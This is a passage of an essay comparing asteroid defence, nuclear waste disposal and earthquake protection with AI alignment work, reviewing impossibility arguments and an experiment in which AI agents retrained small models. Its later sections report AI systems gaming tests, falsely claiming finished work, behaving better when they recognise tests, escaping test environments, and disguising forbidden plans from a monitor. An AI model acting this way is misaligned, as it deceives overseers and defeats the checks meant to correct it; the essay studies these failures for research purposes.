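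The asteroid still had a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon until observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled this out in February 2026. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its diameter as about 61 metres and says it can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century. ScienceAlert's *It's Official* (2026) says astronomers took until 2013 to clear Apophis, discovered in 2004. Neither warning was a mistake. A 3 percent chance of losing a city was a good reason to keep observing 2024 YR4, even though it was going to miss.

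#### How a small chance can justify a large effort

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth from craters and asteroid counts. They calculate the average number of deaths per year by multiplying the annual chance of each kind of impact by the number of people it would probably kill, then adding up the results. For example, an impact with a one in 100 million chance each year that would kill a billion people adds ten deaths a year to the average. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report by the US National Research Council, put the total at 91 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 36,000 for earthquakes.

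If NEO Surveyor allowed people to prevent half of these deaths for 30 years, it would save about 1,400 lives for $1.2 billion, or nearly $900,000 each, not counting the cost of deflecting any asteroids. American regulators will accept far higher costs to save a life on the roads, but charities that hand out bednets can save one for several thousand dollars. On averages alone, asteroid defence is a reasonable purchase for a rich government, but bednets are much better value.

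But the average does not distinguish between 91 deaths every year and 91 million deaths once in a million years. People could reasonably care more about preventing the second, since a society that loses so many people at once might not recover. The National Research Council compared asteroid defence to insurance, except that the premiums go towards preventing the loss instead of paying for it.

This reasoning is less open to the charge of fanaticism than most arguments from tiny probabilities, because astronomers estimate the odds by counting asteroids and craters. Searching for asteroids also reduces the uncertainty. Once astronomers know that a large asteroid will miss Earth for the next hundred years, nobody has to deflect it. Most of the progress against the largest asteroids has come from ruling out impacts in this way.

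### Nuclear waste

Unlike the asteroid hazard, nuclear waste is a problem people created, and they got electricity in return. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years. The leading plan is geological disposal, in which the fuel is sealed in containers and buried deep in stable rock.

In *The Environmental and Ethical Basis of the Geological Disposal of Long-lived Radioactive Waste* (1995), a committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which advises governments of richer countries, argued that burying this waste deep underground was a moral responsibility as well as a technical plan. The committee held that those who produce waste should manage it and pay for it, without imposing undue burdens on later generations. It saw no ethical basis for treating harm to future people as less important than harm today. It also thought nobody should assume that future societies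 will be stable or have better technology. A store that needs guards and repairs could become dangerous if a later society neglected it, so the committee preferred a repository that would stay safe even if everyone forgot about it.

The committee's members were hardly neutral, since they worked in national waste programmes and regulators, some of which were planning repositories. But they set limits on the duty, warning that governments might reduce risk more by spending money elsewhere than by making disposal even safer.

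#### The case for waiting

The committee also described an opposing view, the "rolling present", in which each generation owes the next the skills, money and opportunity to deal with the waste, but doesn't have to dispose of it permanently. Future engineers may have better methods or want the fuel back, and burying it now would make some of their choices for them.

Critics of disposal add that nobody knows enough to bury the waste yet. *Rock Solid?*, Helen Wallace's 2010 review for Greenpeace, lists conditions for a repository to be safe. One is that scientists understand the chemistry well enough to be sure that the containers and the material around them will last for tens of thousands of years.

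The committee replied that a generation that puts off building a repository because storage is cheaper or better technology may come along can't expect its children to decide differently, since they will have the same reasons to wait. US experience is some evidence for this. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, the government abandoned the project in 2010, and spent fuel is still stored at dozens of sites across the country.

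The risk of waiting depends on how long the wait lasts. Suppose each generation has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the stores safe and handing them on in good order. Two generations in a row then have a 99.8 percent chance of success, so a delay of fifty years does little harm. But 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations, and the chance that all of them succeed is under 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they make indefinite waiting hard to defend. They don't show that anyone had to start digging in 1995, and the committee itself called supervised storage very safe in the short term. It proposed working in stages over several decades, so that people could change the plan or even retrieve the waste.

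#### Onkalo

Finland has come closest to doing what the committee wanted. Its repository, Onkalo, lies 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, on the west coast. Posiva, which belongs to the two companies that own Finland's nuclear plants, will seal the spent fuel in canisters of iron and copper and pack clay around them. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura*, planning dates from 1983 and construction began in 2004.

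At the end of 2021, Posiva applied for a licence to operate its repository for spent nuclear fuel. The ministry wanted an opinion from the safety regulator, STUK, within two years, but had to extend the deadline three times. Posiva had switched to a different clay, and STUK needed evidence of how the new one would affect safety over tens of thousands of years (STUK, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*). STUK gave its approval in August 2026. By then, its staff and outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000 (STUK, *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*, 2026).

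Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced that the government had granted the licence on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a repository of this kind. Posiva can't bury anything until STUK has inspected the facility, and it hasn't set a start date. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, and the work should continue until the 2120s. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, said the repository "was built despite not being easy."

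Finland has still left some of the work to later generations, since people not yet born will lower many of the canisters into the rock. But they will inherit a working method and money set aside to pay for it, which is much better than inheriting only the fuel.

The duty in this case fell on companies and governments, which hired people to carry it out. A Finnish geologist who preferred to study volcanoes did nothing wrong by leaving Onkalo to others. It would have been different if nobody had been willing to take the jobs, but a company that offers good salaries and forty years of steady work can usually find staff.

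### Earthquakes

For much of the twentieth century, many seismologists hoped to predict earthquakes from warning signs such as small tremors, changes in groundwater or radon gas escaping from the rock. In 1975 a burst of small tremors helped persuade Chinese officials to evacuate much of the city of Haicheng before a large earthquake. The next year an earthquake struck Tangshan without an official warning and killed more than 240,000 people.

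Moderate earthquakes had struck Parkfield, a village in California, about every 22 years. American scientists predicted the next one for around 1988 and were 95 percent confident that it would happen before 1993. They surrounded the fault with instruments, but the earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning beforehand.

*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia, 1997) argued that more than a century of research had produced no reliable method of prediction. It attributed this to how earthquakes grow. A small slip on a fault may stop after a few metres or spread for hundreds of kilometres, depending on fine details of stress and rock that nobody can measure. If so, large earthquakes start in much the same way as small ones, and there may be no early sign that distinguishes them.

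Geller and his colleagues didn't think it mattered much in practice whether earthquake prediction was impossible or just extremely hard. They argued that each failure made success less likely the next time, and that a thorough search for warning signs would take decades with no guarantee of finding any. They therefore advised against investing heavily in prediction research. Max Wyss, a seismologist who disagreed, replied that past failures don't prove prediction is impossible. He was right, but their advice depended only on the weaker claim that the money would do more good elsewhere.

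#### Protection without prediction

Seismologists can still forecast earthquakes as an insurer forecasts car crashes, by estimating how likely they are over a given period. In 2015 the US Geological Survey put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years at 72 percent. Such forecasts don't give a date, but engineers can use them to decide how strong a building should be. American codes have often used the level of shaking that has a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If *p* is the chance of exceeding that level in any one year, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.02, so *p* is about 0.0004 and the level is exceeded about once in 2,500 years on average.

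In 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti, which had no effective building code. A few weeks later, one of magnitude 8.8 released about 500 times as much energy in Chile, which had strict codes, and killed about 500 people. The comparison exaggerates the effect of codes, because the Haitian earthquake struck right beside the capital. Codes also have to be enforced. Turkey had a modern one when earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in 2023, but many builders had ignored it and the government had repeatedly pardoned illegal construction.

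Early warning systems alert people seconds before strong shaking arrives. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves at about six kilometres per second and slower, more destructive ones at about three and a half. Sensors near the source pick up the fast waves and send an alert ahead of the slow ones. In a town 100 kilometres away, the strong shaking arrives after about 29 seconds. If the system takes six seconds to send the alert, people there have about 23 seconds to get under a table, and trains can start to brake. People right above the source get no warning.

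#### The L'Aquila trial

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local laboratory technician was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department, the national emergency agency, held a meeting of experts in the city. In a television interview recorded just beforehand, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said that the small shocks were a good sign because they released energy. He agreed with the reporter that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

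Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter, and in October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison. Thousands of scientists protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. But the judge, Marco Billi, had accepted that nobody could have predicted it. He held the seven responsible for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public reassuring and contradictory information. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally slept outdoors after strong tremors, and relatives testified that victims had stayed inside that night because of what the experts had said.

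In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It found that what they had said at the meeting was consistent with the science of the time, and that they weren't to blame for what De Bernardinis had told the public. It upheld his conviction but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

The appeal judges' distinction seems right. "Ought" implies "can", so nobody had a duty to predict the earthquake. But people can avoid claiming to know more than they do, and that duty is stricter when others will rely on their words to decide where to sleep. An honest message was awkward to give because a burst of small tremors can make a large earthquake a hundred times more likely and still leave it unlikely. If the chance on a given day rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, an official who evacuates the city every time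 will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. The official could still tell people the odds and remind them that some of their houses were weak.

An AI company could make De Bernardinis's mistake if its safety researchers reported finding no evidence of danger and its spokesman told the public that the system was safe.

### Applying these arguments to newer problems

The argument for asteroid defence applies to another problem only if people can solve its parts separately, check that each solution works, and rely on the parts to work together. Astronomers' results stay useful whichever deflection method engineers choose, and NASA could rehearse on an asteroid that threatened nobody. Alignment researchers can divide up their problem too. For example, one team can look for signs of deception while another limits what a system can do. But an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when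 it is being tested. Researchers may also learn little about a stronger system from rehearsing on a weak one.

The argument about nuclear waste applies only where somebody created the danger, benefited from it and can afford to deal with it. AI companies fit this description fairly well, but it would be odd for one of them to cite its duty to deal with the danger as a reason to build a more dangerous system. The committee at the Nuclear Energy Agency also said that people should consider the burden of managing waste before they start new projects. Nuclear companies mostly started the projects first, and they could put off dealing with the waste because used fuel can sit fairly safely in a pool for decades. A trained AI system that nobody runs is perhaps as safe as the stored fuel, provided nobody steals it, but its owner earns nothing from it.

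Turning to protective work, as earthquake scientists did, makes sense when the protection works without a solution to the original problem, and the case is stronger if the danger doesn't adapt. A capable AI system, or a criminal using one, might look for weak points in the protection, which an earthquake can't do. People also can't prevent earthquakes, but they could decide not to build a dangerous AI system. Protective work is therefore a poor excuse for building one, though it may still limit the damage if somebody else does.

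Plenty of this work doesn't require a breakthrough in alignment. Banks and power companies can fix weak software and keep offline backups. If the researcher takes the hospital job, she could do some of this work there by making sure doctors can still read their patients' scans when an attack has shut down everything else.

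## Whether AI alignment is impossible, too hard or within reach

Protective work like this would matter even more if alignment were impossible. Some writers claim to have shown that it is, while AI companies report experiments in which models' behaviour improved measurably within days. What the researcher could achieve by joining the field depends partly on whether the impossibility arguments or the experiments are better evidence about the problem that worries her.

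### Arguments for impossibility

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people will never fully control an AI system much more intelligent than they are. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more judgement pulls over somewhere safe, or guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A car with complete discretion takes the passenger to the gym without being told to, because the exercise would be good for him. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both safety and control, because literal obedience exposes people to foolish or malicious orders and discretion takes control away from them.

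This is an argument against *perfect* safety and control. Yampolskiy considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that with risks of extinction "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a method that halved a 10 percent chance of extinction would still save 400 million lives in expectation. The remaining 5 percent risk doesn't make that benefit irrelevant to whether someone has a duty to work on alignment.

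He also quotes a short proof that nobody can keep *every* AI system safe. Even if somebody builds a system and proves that it is safe, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards and distribute the result. That is true, but it concerns people who deliberately make a system dangerous. It gives governments a reason to guard the most capable systems, but it doesn't show that the original builder failed.

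Other impossibility arguments rely on the theory of computation. In the 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. So no test could sort all possible AI systems into harmful and harmless ones. But engineers only have to check the programs they decide to build. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The team managed this because it had written the code, about 8,700 lines, with the proof in mind. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

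This reply works only if developers choose designs that someone can check. They now train enormous networks, and nobody has proved anything comparable about any of them. The impossibility results are therefore a better objection to how companies build AI now than to alignment itself.

Yampolskiy includes several people who disagree with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one working design would refute it. He also said he would feel very relaxed about people's chances if they had 200 years and no penalty for failing, so his pessimism is about the time available and the lack of second chances. Paul Christiano thought that the failure to solve alignment so far was weak evidence that it is impossible. Baumann put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals at about 80 percent, partly because designers can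 set a system's goals and inner structure however they like. That reason looks weaker now that engineers train systems without choosing their goals directly.

In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan called alignment "a fool's errand". He argues that a language model could learn a practically infinite number of functions, or rules for turning inputs into outputs, but researchers can observe its behaviour in only a finite number of situations, none of which gives it real power over humanity. One function the model might have learned is "tell humans the truth". Another is to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Both fit everything anyone could observe before that date, and there are infinitely many functions like the second. Arvan thinks that looking inside the model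 doesn't help, because that evidence is finite too. He concludes that people can keep AI in line only the way they keep each other in line, through policing, military force and social incentives.

Although the date has passed, Arvan could choose another. But his argument would also apply to nearly everything people know from experience. All the bread people have eaten is consistent with the hypothesis that bread becomes poisonous next Tuesday. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but people don't have to treat them all as equally likely, and training may make some functions far more likely than others. Arvan's own remedy also relies on inference from past experience, since nobody can observe in advance that a threat of punishment will deter a powerful AI system.

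His argument is much stronger when there is a specific reason to expect a model to behave differently in tests and in real use. If training penalises a model for the bad behaviour that testers catch, it is fairly natural for the model to learn to behave well when someone is testing it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well after noticing. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible.

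The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also question whether alignment is viable, without relying on a formal proof. One of their worries is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's. Arguments like this bear on how likely a researcher is to succeed, but she can still try.

### What the companies' own researchers report

According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger admitted in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This is still the most informative recent statement about how hard the problem is. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had little commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty. But the lack of a plan doesn't rule out somebody finding one next year.

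Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have been more optimistic, saying that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. According to PBS, the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 had first escaped their testing environments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from AI companies' own tests. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. Most users don't set impossible tasks, but alignment researchers do set very hard ones and may not know which are impossible.

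### An experiment with automated researchers

The best evidence that parts of alignment are within reach is an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small, freely available model.

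Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it significantly damaged the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

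The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of its gap to 1.0. The study combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53 percent.

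Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

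The people did better than this suggests. They submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Scores are partly luck, so the best of 150 will look better than it is. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average over all their ideas. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20 percent ahead of the best human idea. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison.

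More surprisingly, the study's agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a person's idea. If this result holds up, a researcher who joins the field to think of new ways to make models less flattering may add very little.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

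All of this concerns failures that people already know how to measure. The agents have no score to improve when a failure is new, or so rare that no test detects it, and a dangerous system's worst behaviour could easily be both. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The monitor caught it largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing as they reasoned, which Anthropic warns future models might not do.

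### What one more researcher adds

In 2023, people often put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning. The 300 figure came from Stephen McAleese, who listed the field's organisations, estimated how many full-time staff each had, and added them up. He repeated the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and got about 600, plus 500 people doing non-technical work such as policy. This method misses people at organisations that aren't on the list, and it depends on his judgement of who counts.

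If the field has always doubled every three years, as these counts suggest, it had done roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work by 2026. That is less than a third of the 10,000 assumed earlier in the model of problems of unknown difficulty. With the same upper limit of 10 million, her next year of work has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of completing the solution. If the problem must be solved within ten years and the field keeps growing at the same rate, it will have done about 33,000 researcher-years by the deadline, and the chance that her year decides whether the problem is solved in time falls to about 0.4 in 100,000.

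Automated researchers could lower her chance much more than new recruits do. If agents did the equivalent of a million researcher-years before the deadline, her chance would fall to about a thirtieth of that. But this applies only to work the agents can do reliably. She adds more by working on problems whose answers nobody can score automatically, provided her judgement about them is good.

Her contribution also depends on what the field lacks. Money has not been the main constraint for promising technical projects. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Experiments like the August study need little computing power, since each attempt took half an hour on one chip. Computing power will matter more for studying failures that appear only when a large model works by itself for days.

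Experienced people seem scarcer. When a field doubles in three years, at least half of its members have been there for less than three years, and somebody has to supervise them. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). Many teams wanted people who could run experiments quickly and well, and growing organisations wanted people who could manage others. The demand for quick experimenters may have fallen, because AI agents now do some of that work for $4 an hour. A newcomer who needs a lot of supervision could slow the field down at first. A year of work from someone who can supervise is worth more than the average researcher-year in the model.

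### Leaving the problem to future AI systems

If AI agents are becoming good at alignment research, people could leave most of the problem to them. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats whether models can help align themselves as part of the larger question of how alignment can keep up as models improve.

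Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how the plan might work. Developers build an agent and confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The agent then helps them align a slightly more capable successor and check whether it is scheming. That successor helps with the next one in the same way, and people hand over more of the research at each step. As long as each step is small, each agent should be capable of the work it needs to do.

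An early agent could scheme and sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none does. Some research tasks have answers that people can check, such as whether a program runs. Others require judgements that people often get wrong without noticing, such as whether good behaviour in tests means that a much more capable system will behave well. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that people don't catch. The agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

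Combining the evidence is another difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that a model is scheming, that each of three tests would miss a scheming model 10 percent of the time, and that an honest model always passes. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all three has about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming. If they all share the same blind spot, passing all three gives no more evidence than passing one, and the chance is about 9 percent. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of their studies might provide much less evidence than they appear to. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but here the developers might discover it by releasing a dangerous system.

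This undermines the idea that people can stop working on alignment until better agents arrive. Somebody has to find out how to train agents for tasks that people can't check, or how to break those tasks into parts they can check. If the agents do that research too, developers need some other reason to trust the result. None of this shows that people should refuse the agents' help, since human researchers also make correlated mistakes and there are only a few hundred of them.

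### What follows from difficulty

People who agree that AI alignment is extremely hard can still draw opposite conclusions. Some think working on it now matters less, because nobody will solve it before powerful AI arrives. Others think companies should slow down until somebody has solved it.

This disagreement comes up over philosophical questions in alignment, such as how an AI system should combine its users' conflicting preferences. Some people would postpone these questions because philosophers can spend decades on one and convince hardly anybody. They would rather build AI assistants that accept correction and don't act on philosophical views of their own. People could then ask the assistants to set out every position, the objections to it and the replies.

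People who favor slowing down reply that philosophers who have read the same arguments already disagree about which are right, so a much longer list of arguments might not help. They also expect that people in a hurry would let the assistants decide.

The case for postponing depends on people having trustworthy assistants before they need the answers, and using them to find those answers. It also depends on AI arriving at about the same time whatever anyone does. The case for slowing down depends on governments or companies being able to delay AI, on researchers using the time well, and on their needing more time rather than more capable assistants. If a question needs 200 years of human thought, a five-year pause achieves little by itself.

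People might postpone alignment research because they think it can safely wait, or only because they think it is hopeless in the time available. These views differ mainly on whether people need to solve alignment before they build powerful AI. Only the second gives a reason to delay building it, since going ahead without a solution would still be dangerous.

The two conclusions are also compatible in practice, because they concern different questions. A researcher can decide that a particular problem is too hard to be worth her next five years, work on something more tractable, and still support a slowdown because nobody has solved the hard one. An AI company can't use the same reasoning to justify continuing AI development, because its decision helps determine how much time everybody has.

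### Standards for safety research

Poor alignment research can be worse than none if it persuades a company that a dangerous system is safe. Navaie (2026) therefore argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the usual standards of machine learning are too weak. A 99.9 percent success rate would be excellent for most tasks, but the remaining 0.1 percent could include a catastrophe. Navaie wants stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe. He cites aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he accepts that nobody can calculate such a figure for AI.

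He proposes a code with eight principles. Under it, researchers should register their plans in advance, release their data and code unless that would be dangerous, report failures as well as successes, and claim no more than their evidence supports. For any major safety claim, they should commission at least one independent team to try to prove them wrong. They should keep a running record of what they don't know and label speculation as speculation.

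To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice.

| Sign of good practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40 |
| Has independent verification | 0 | 0–28 |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98 |
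| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40 |

Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie judged them all himself. He calls the results indicative and is working on a larger study with a second judge. Still, finding no independent verification in ten papers would be surprising if the practice were common.

The August experiment does fairly well by these standards. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and the paper is clear about the study's limits. Anthropic's blog titled it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title drops "reliably" and mentions only well-characterised failures, which is closer to what the evidence supports. The experiment still lacks a hostile test by outsiders. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported in March that a similar agent reduced flattery and political bias, but both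 projects came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

Strict standards have drawbacks. A team of three may not be able to pay for a hostile replication, and a company could satisfy the rule by hiring friendly replicators. Navaie also says that following his code wouldn't certify any system as safe. But checking other people's results is useful work that doesn't require an original idea about how to solve alignment. Chen and colleagues have published their code and tests, so the researcher could begin by trying to break their methods, without joining an AI company.
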